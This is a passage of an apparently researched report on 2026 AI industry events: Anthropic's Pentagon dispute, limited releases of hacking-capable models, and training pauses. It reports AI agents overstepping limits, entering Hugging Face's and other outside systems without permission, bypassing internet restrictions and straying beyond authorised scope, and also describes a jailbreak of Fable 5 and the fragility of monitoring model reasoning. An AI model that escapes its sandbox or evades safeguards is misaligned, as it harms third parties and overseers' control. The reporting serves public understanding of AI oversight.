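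In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each exception. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. A clause permitting all lawful uses would therefore permit some of the surveillance he feared. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, because he considered current AI too unreliable. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to help the department make them more reliable. Better technology could remove that objection, but his objection to surveillance would remain until the law changed.

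### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. xAI had already accepted the department's standard, and that week City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* noted that rivals had signed broader agreements than Anthropic would.

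Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

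Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying the department's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). Amodei said that if the department chose another supplier, Anthropic would help it switch without disrupting military operations and would keep Claude available for as long as necessary on the terms Anthropic had proposed.

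At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The Decoder's *The Pentagon OpenAI Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* reported that OpenAI made its own agreement within hours. OpenAI published parts of the contract on 28 February and added stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March. The department formally designated Anthropic on 3 March.

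### What OpenAI's contract says

Anthropic wanted its contract to ban two specific uses of Claude, whether or not the law also banned them. If the department broke either ban, Anthropic could end the contract or sue, but it would first have to find out, and it could not see how the department used Claude.

A contract that refers to existing law forbids only what is already illegal. The supplier gains a remedy if the customer breaks the law, but it has no say over harmful uses that are legal.

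A technical safeguard makes a use harder or impossible, for instance by blocking a request or keeping the model off certain machines. It does not depend on the customer's good faith, but it works only against uses the supplier can detect or physically prevent.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that relies mainly on existing law and technical safeguards. An amendment brought the contract closer to a ban on surveillance.

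| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's first published terms | OpenAI's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Wide use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law | Unchanged |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data |
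| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with current AI | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Unchanged |
| Technical control | No way to enforce the limits on the military version of Claude | Cloud access only, with filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and cleared OpenAI staff involved | Unchanged |

The amendment covers commercially acquired data, so it addresses Amodei's example. OpenAI also said the department had given assurances that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The department had thus accepted much of what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some uncertainty. If analysts search a large purchased database for foreign suspects and collect details about thousands of Americans in the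 process, the department could argue that it did not deliberately monitor them.

The clause on weapons is further from Anthropic's demand. It applies only where another rule requires human control, and Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that only department policy regulates autonomous weapons specifically. The department could therefore loosen the rule the clause depends on. OpenAI had already said that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not widen the permitted uses. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI's claim appears to be incorrect. The wording gives their view some support, because it cites a dated version of the department's directive when it requires testing but mentions "Department policy" without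 a date in the sentence about human control.

OpenAI's stronger argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the contract does not provide. This would keep OpenAI's models out of a drone that has lost its connection, though a connected weapon could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud. Cloud-only access offers less protection against surveillance, because large databases can be analysed in the cloud. OpenAI would have to rely on its filters and staff to distinguish surveillance of Americans from permitted intelligence work.

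OpenAI's public description of its limits is also firmer than the published clause, which makes the prohibition on directing autonomous weapons depend on other rules. In its national security principles of July 2026, OpenAI says its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

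### Who should set the limits?

The department argues that elected leaders answer to voters for military decisions and company executives do not. Trump wrote that the commander-in-chief should decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system that military operations depend on, because commanders then can't be certain the system will work.

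This argument is persuasive against a supplier that might interfere during an operation, but less so against a limit that the supplier states before signing, since the department can buy elsewhere. A use can also be "lawful" without elected legislators having approved it. If department policy is the main restriction on autonomous weapons, the department can change that restriction itself.

Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the company had tried to interfere. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports government evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The government also cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. The California court described a similar episode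 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. It found no sign that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's solution.

The department preferred OpenAI even though OpenAI kept the power to run and update filters on the department's requests, while Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the military version of Claude. Worries about interference don't easily explain that choice. The department seems to have cared more about whether a supplier accepted its authority over lawful use than about whether the supplier could block a request.

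### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government had denied the company a fair process. She also noted that the department was still pursuing a contract immediately after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling prevented the government from imposing wider penalties on Anthropic for its views, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

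The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

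The results differ partly because the cases involve different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority did not require hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required it.

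The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The Washington majority attributed the designation to the failed negotiations and found "no causal connection" between it and Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Under Lin's reasoning, a supplier that refuses a contract term can lose the contract but has some protection if the government then punishes it for speaking out. Under the Washington ruling, the refusal itself can lead to exclusion from the department's supply chain.

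On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation remained in force while the request was pending.

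### Google's weapons pledge and the employees' appeals

Google had once promised similar limits. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and in its AI Principles that June it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

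Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the new principles partly by citing global competition for AI leadership and their belief that democracies should lead.

Some employees wanted Google to restore such limits. On 26 February 2026, the day Anthropic refused, more than 100 of them asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for similar restrictions on military use of Google's Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In March, OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists supporting briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges and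 several technology trade groups.

The employees were trying to solve a coordination problem. A company that refuses alone loses the work to a rival, but the department would have found it much harder to replace all the leading suppliers at once. The appeal did not stop Google from later reaching an agreement. OpenAI's management showed solidarity in a different way, by asking the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company and saying publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

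### What refusing cost Anthropic

The direct loss was small for Anthropic. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and contracts with government agencies provided less than 1% of annual revenue, according to the share prospectus described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

The designation could cost far more, because it also affects contractors who use Claude in their work for the department. In March Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and it later claimed to have lost billions in business. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise its losses, because it was seeking relief from the court. In the prospectus, it wrote only that it "may experience material revenue losses", so the total remains uncertain.

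Anthropic also lost its position inside the department. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that officials were close to completing the move. On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, said the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two exceptions in the court record.

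Some customers favored Anthropic for refusing, and Claude's app overtook ChatGPT to reach first place in Apple's App Store. OpenAI responded to strong criticism by publishing its contract terms and answering questions online. The app ranking shows new interest in Claude, but not how many people kept using it or paid for it.

Investors were not put off either. They had valued Anthropic at $380 billion on 12 February, and it raised about $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The listing valued the company at almost $2 trillion. Most of that increase probably had little to do with the dispute, since demand for AI was growing quickly, but a company could evidently decline this contract and still prosper. A smaller company that depended on defence work might not have survived the same penalties.

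### Did rivals weaken its bargaining position?

Hegseth's remark about "many other vendors" is direct evidence that he used Anthropic's rivals as leverage. xAI's acceptance made the threat more believable. OpenAI signed only after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, so its signature can't have caused Anthropic's exclusion. The prospect of a deal with OpenAI may still have encouraged the government to act.

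The other suppliers could not immediately replace Claude. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities". The military used it to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, and the department needed until about October to move its classified work. The department therefore still wanted Claude in February, but because Anthropic's rivals were willing to sign, it could expect to replace Claude within months and could tolerate the disruption.

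A united refusal might have secured better terms, since the department accepted a specific limit on surveillance from OpenAI within days. But it might also have led the government to use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had already threatened. The department may also have been more willing to grant OpenAI an exception because the company had already accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general principle.

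The government's penalties changed the payoffs for every supplier. In the earlier tables, a company that declines while its rival deploys gets 0. If the government imposes a penalty of *f* for declining, that company gets −*f*, while deploying too would still get it 1 − *k*, where *k* is its own loss from deploying. Declining is therefore better only if *k* exceeds 1 + *f*. Anthropic acted as if its *k* was at least that large.

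The penalty also affects companies that would hold back if they trusted others to do so. In the assurance game, a company needed to believe there was at least a 50% chance that its rival would also hold back. If a lone refuser gets −1 instead of 0, and the government can't afford to penalise all its suppliers together, the threshold becomes:

(1 + 1) / [(3 − 2) + (1 + 1)] = 2/3

A public example made of one company can therefore discourage the others from refusing, even if they share its concerns.

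### What the companies had said beforehand

Before the deadline, Anthropic had stated its limits in its contracts and in public, and it did not make them depend on what rivals accepted. The event that would trigger a refusal was easy to verify because the department demanded in writing that suppliers permit all lawful uses. At the deadline, Anthropic kept to its limits and accepted the loss. This is better evidence than its safety roadmap that Anthropic is willing to accept losses, although the government contracts directly at stake were a small part of its business.

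After signing, OpenAI said it had previously stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. It had published no test for readiness, so outsiders can't tell whether readiness or Anthropic's exclusion determined the timing. OpenAI published its three red lines together with the agreement, then strengthened one under criticism. As far as outsiders can see, it has kept to its account of the contract, but the department's use of the models is classified.

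Google made the clearest promise, in 2018, and did not make it conditional on what competitors did. It openly withdrew the promise a year before the dispute, so its agreement with the department broke no policy in force at the time. Employees who had relied on the promise had to ask for the same limits again, without a written commitment to cite.

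## Limited release of models with strong hacking abilities, April to September 2026

While Anthropic was fighting the US government over military use, it finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. From April 2026, Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Google also limited some of their cybersecurity models to approved users.

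These models are contested because repairing software and attacking it both begin with finding a flaw. A maintainer can fix the flaw with a patch, but an attacker who learns of it first can use it to break in. Both may send the model the same request, so the developer has to judge who is asking and why, often with little information. Attackers also benefit from delay, because a patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Withholding the model from everyone would leave defenders worse off if attackers soon found a similar one elsewhere.

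### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI had already faced this problem on 5 February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. This was the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

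OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three sets of tests, which used professional hacking challenges, real flaws in web applications and simulated networks. The previous Codex model had not performed consistently enough to count as High, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three sets. OpenAI said the results did not prove that the model was High, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders, but that it could no longer rule out that possibility.

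Paying ChatGPT customers could use the model immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full access through its API, which lets other software call a model automatically and at scale, and limited high-risk security work to vetted professionals. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to a weaker model, GPT-5.2.

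The Preparedness Framework also calls for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left these out. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

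Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's case, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company explained it only in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

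The dispute matters legally because California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too small to deter a company of OpenAI's size. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher adds that no independent body settles such disputes before a company releases its model.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

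Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access to it through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop rival models. More than 40 other organisations also received access.

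Anthropic said it limited the release to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely (Willison (2026)). It hoped to release a model this strong to all its customers once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

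By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That day the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. It also said defenders could now find flaws faster than they could check, report and patch them.

Limiting the release may also have helped Anthropic's marketing, since a company that calls its model too dangerous for general sale is also advertising the model's capability to customers and investors. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (the units of text used for billing), about five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8. But it also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so much of the early use brought in no revenue, and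 it gave up general sales of its best model for two months. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and the publicity may have been valuable, so it is hard to infer the company's motive from its finances. The flaws are better evidence that the danger was real, because the software's maintainers can check each one.

### OpenAI's answer within a week

On 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests for legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company was expanding its vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only customers in the highest tiers could get the new model, beginning with a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers.

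OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The remark describes Anthropic's Glasswing fairly well, though OpenAI did not name the company. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many people depend on, while OpenAI invited defenders to apply and preferred objective criteria such as identity checks. A security consultant for a small hospital would have a better chance of getting access under OpenAI's system. But an identity check reveals little about what someone intends to do, and a programme with thousands of members gives attackers more accounts to steal.

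Anthropic kept its most capable model from the public, whereas OpenAI already offered GPT-5.4 widely and reserved a version with fewer restrictions for approved users.

### Fable 5 and its suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests about hacking and for most requests about biology or chemistry, and Opus 4.8 answers the ones they flag. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also began keeping records of all traffic on both models for 30 days to help detect attacks spread across many requests.

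Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief initial session. This makes the outsiders' result less reassuring, because a determined attacker could spend much longer than AISI did.

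The timing is also awkward for Anthropic. On 2 June it wrote that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" the safeguards a general release would need. A week later it called Fable 5's safeguards robust enough. Anthropic says it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so it may have been close to finishing when it made the earlier statement. But it had not said what result would count as good enough. Nolan (2026) also noted, in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company had confidentially filed to list its shares just over a week before the launch. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 then because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

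Three days after the launch, the US government prohibited Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including those in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. This was the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

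The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

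Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. It also reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI was judging the safeguards as a whole, which doesn't show how serious Amazon's finding was.

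The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department said it could restore the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments.

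### Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. OpenAI complied and delayed the full public launch. Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

OpenAI imposed stricter controls of its own on GPT-6 Astra, which it warned in August might be Critical in cybersecurity. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and promised that government agencies and independent organisations would evaluate the model before deployment (Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*).

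OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Rediff reported that the company had delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections. OpenAI would at first limit the most advanced hacking features to vetted users, and offer wider defensive use through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Some critics thought an OpenAI model had reached the Critical level earlier. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to meet the criteria. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the attack. If Calvin is right about the other model, the stricter rules should have applied before OpenAI's August warning.

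A separate dispute was about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra. Most reasoning models work through a problem in text that people can check. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, warned that Astra's reported design moved some of this reasoning into internal calculations that nobody can read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the change was more limited than some reports implied, but agreed that monitoring models by reading their reasoning was fragile and getting weaker.

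Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber at almost the same time, with access for selected users through a programme called Fairwind. It released the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash alongside the Cyber model.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Time since a rival's move | Who got access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | First in the sequence | Paying ChatGPT customers; vetted professionals for high-risk work | Refusals, monitoring, rerouting to GPT-5.2, limited API access |
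| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 61 days after GPT-5.3-Codex | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Selection of users |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | 7 days after Mythos Preview | Customers in the highest vetted tiers | Identity checks, possible limits on use that OpenAI cannot see |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 56 days after GPT-5.4-Cyber | General public | Classifiers, rerouting to Opus 4.8, 30-day records |
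| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 56 days after GPT-5.4-Cyber | Glasswing partners | Selection of users, 30-day records |
| GPT-5.6 | By 26 June | Up to 17 days after Fable 5 | Vetted partners at first | Access limits requested by the government |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rated 1 September | 84 days after Fable 5 | Vetted users for the most advanced hacking features | Access limits, stronger protections built during the delay |
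| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 2 September | 148 days after Mythos Preview | Selected users in Fairwind | Access limits |

### How long Mythos Preview's lead lasted

Anthropic's head start in hacking ability seems to have lasted between two and five months. On 9 June it still claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. By 1 September OpenAI had reported that Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of known flaws and had found two previously unknown flaws in another evaluation. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI apparently had one in three.

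These are the developers' own claims and do not come from a common test. Later figures in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* have the same weakness. Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on one cybersecurity test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but each company used its own set of tasks, so the scores are not comparable.

Comparisons between Anthropic's own models are more reliable. On the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6%, higher than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations. Anthropic's protection for its general products therefore came to depend on the safeguards, because such hacking ability was no longer confined to a restricted model.

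### Copied restraint or earlier release?

OpenAI's first response doesn't show the increased reluctance to release strong models after April that copying Anthropic's restraint should have produced. OpenAI had launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before Mythos Preview, and probably needed more than a week to prepare a specially trained model. In April it said that its current safeguards were good enough for broad deployment of its existing models, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for stronger models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) mentions "Anthropic envy" as a possible explanation, but also describes an emerging, safer way to release such models.

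Anthropic could also have copied OpenAI. In February OpenAI was already sending risky requests to a weaker model and offering vetted professionals more access. Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes the similarity. But Anthropic had used classifiers on earlier models, so the companies may have reached the design independently.

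The second reading, that restricted access let companies release sooner, fits Fable 5 better. Anthropic said it had made the safeguards deliberately broad to release the model "both safely and quickly". It could accept blocking many legitimate security requests because its most important security customers had Mythos 5. Without the restricted version, it would have had to make the classifiers more precise first or disappoint those customers. Releasing sooner in this way need not be less safe, since the main drawback of an overly broad filter is that it blocks harmless requests.

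The limited release of Mythos Preview is harder to explain as a way to release sooner. Anthropic kept the model from the public for 63 days when, by its own account, no competitor had anything as strong, though defenders got it earlier than they would have if Anthropic had waited for better safeguards. OpenAI's delay of Astra also looks like real restraint, but OpenAI's own framework and the Hugging Face attack gave the company reasons to be careful that were unrelated to Anthropic.

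Government pressure explains some of the restrictions without either reading. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, and Altman's complaint suggests that he would have preferred a different process. A restriction that applies to both companies makes holding back less commercially harmful, since neither can take the other's customers while it lasts. But the government intervened case by case, so a developer could not count on its rival facing the same limit.

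Anthropic's restraint may have had a less visible effect on OpenAI. By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave OpenAI no grounds to lower its safeguards under the clause on rivals in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

### What open models do to restriction

Restriction works only for a while, because open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones by months. Kimi K2.7, a successor to the open-weight Kimi K2, was among the weaker models that Anthropic tested on the flaws in Amazon's report. It found the same flaws, so blocking Fable 5 from finding them did little to stop an attacker who could use Kimi. Restriction could still delay attackers who needed a model capable of the harder work that distinguished Mythos.

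The value of that time depends on how fast defenders can repair software. Suppose defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws and patch 1,000 a month. If an equally capable open model appears after five months, attackers can use it to look for the remaining 5,000. If defenders patch 2,000 a month, none remain. Doubling the speed of repair helps as much in this example as doubling the delay to ten months, and a company can do more to speed up repair than to delay someone else's release of weights. Anthropic's plan to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them therefore makes sense.

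A general release may also shorten the delay, because other developers can send a model large numbers of requests and train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude and warns that the resulting models could lack proper safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers therefore send suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8. Limiting a model to a few hundred known organisations makes distillation harder still.

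As open models improve, companies will also find it easier to argue that their own restrictions achieve little. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that the model's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market. It is also drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak would score low on one of the scale's four criteria if weaker, widely available models could do what it makes possible. This comparison is reasonable for a single finding, but here too the baseline rises with every release.

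### The conditions set in advance

OpenAI had the most specific written rules before it acted. As a precaution, it treated the High threshold as met in February and put some safeguards in place. Whether it did everything it had promised depends on how one reads the disputed sentence about autonomy, which it publicly reinterpreted at release without first amending the framework. In September it rated Astra Critical, delayed parts of the release and restricted the most dangerous features, which is consistent with taking its own threshold seriously. Outsiders still cannot check whether the new protections are sufficient. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains how the company approves users and suspends accounts for suspicious activity, but not how much misuse it would tolerate before withdrawing a model.

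In April, Anthropic said that a general release would require safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. In June, it said it had met this condition and published supporting test results. It had set no pass mark, so outsiders cannot verify its change of position between 2 and 9 June. The condition was loose enough to cover either decision, so Anthropic did not need to change its policy.

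The launch through Fairwind shows that Google restricted its cybersecurity model, but not whether an earlier threshold required it to. Neither Anthropic's condition for Fable 5 nor OpenAI's thresholds for High and Critical depended on what a rival had released.

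## Pauses, pledges to slow down and new launches, July to November 2026

As well as restricting who could use their models, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some model development in the summer of 2026. In September both chief executives called for the industry to slow down, and ten days later both companies launched new models. These months are a fairly direct test of whether rivals hold back when one developer does.

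The pauses followed security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI models being tested entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had entered outside systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

### What each company stopped

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it then reviewed each research project separately, letting some resume under new controls and requiring further changes to others. It also halted some training for two weeks and held back larger reinforcement learning runs until it had set stricter requirements for them. It restarted the main run on 28 August.

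Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributed the pause to an agent that bypassed its internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

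In November, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, for its next model. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming | Was it met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Some frontier training, including some for Astra | Two weeks | Stronger controls on each project | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
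| OpenAI, larger runs | Large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Main run until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | From late September; end date unclear | Confidence in additional safeguards | Only OpenAI can judge |
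| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | Past the planned date | Meeting OpenAI's internal "bar" | Not when OpenAI shelved it |
| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining planned for November | At least six weeks, to January | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Anthropic will decide in January |
| Anthropic, releases | General release of new frontier models | Still in force on 30 November | Better classifiers for detecting misuse | Not by 30 November |

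The companies set most of these conditions after stopping, and they also decide whether they have met them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, refers to the September pause in the past tense but gives no end date.

The pauses took time and money. OpenAI said in August that its new security measures had required substantial engineering work and had delayed research. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, so the delay probably mattered more.

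Anthropic did not respond to OpenAI's August pause with a similar one. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did interrupt some work that summer, but apparently in response to its own incidents. Rivals also had little chance to join OpenAI's two-week halt, because OpenAI did not announce it until 18 August, apparently after it had ended.

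### The calls to slow down

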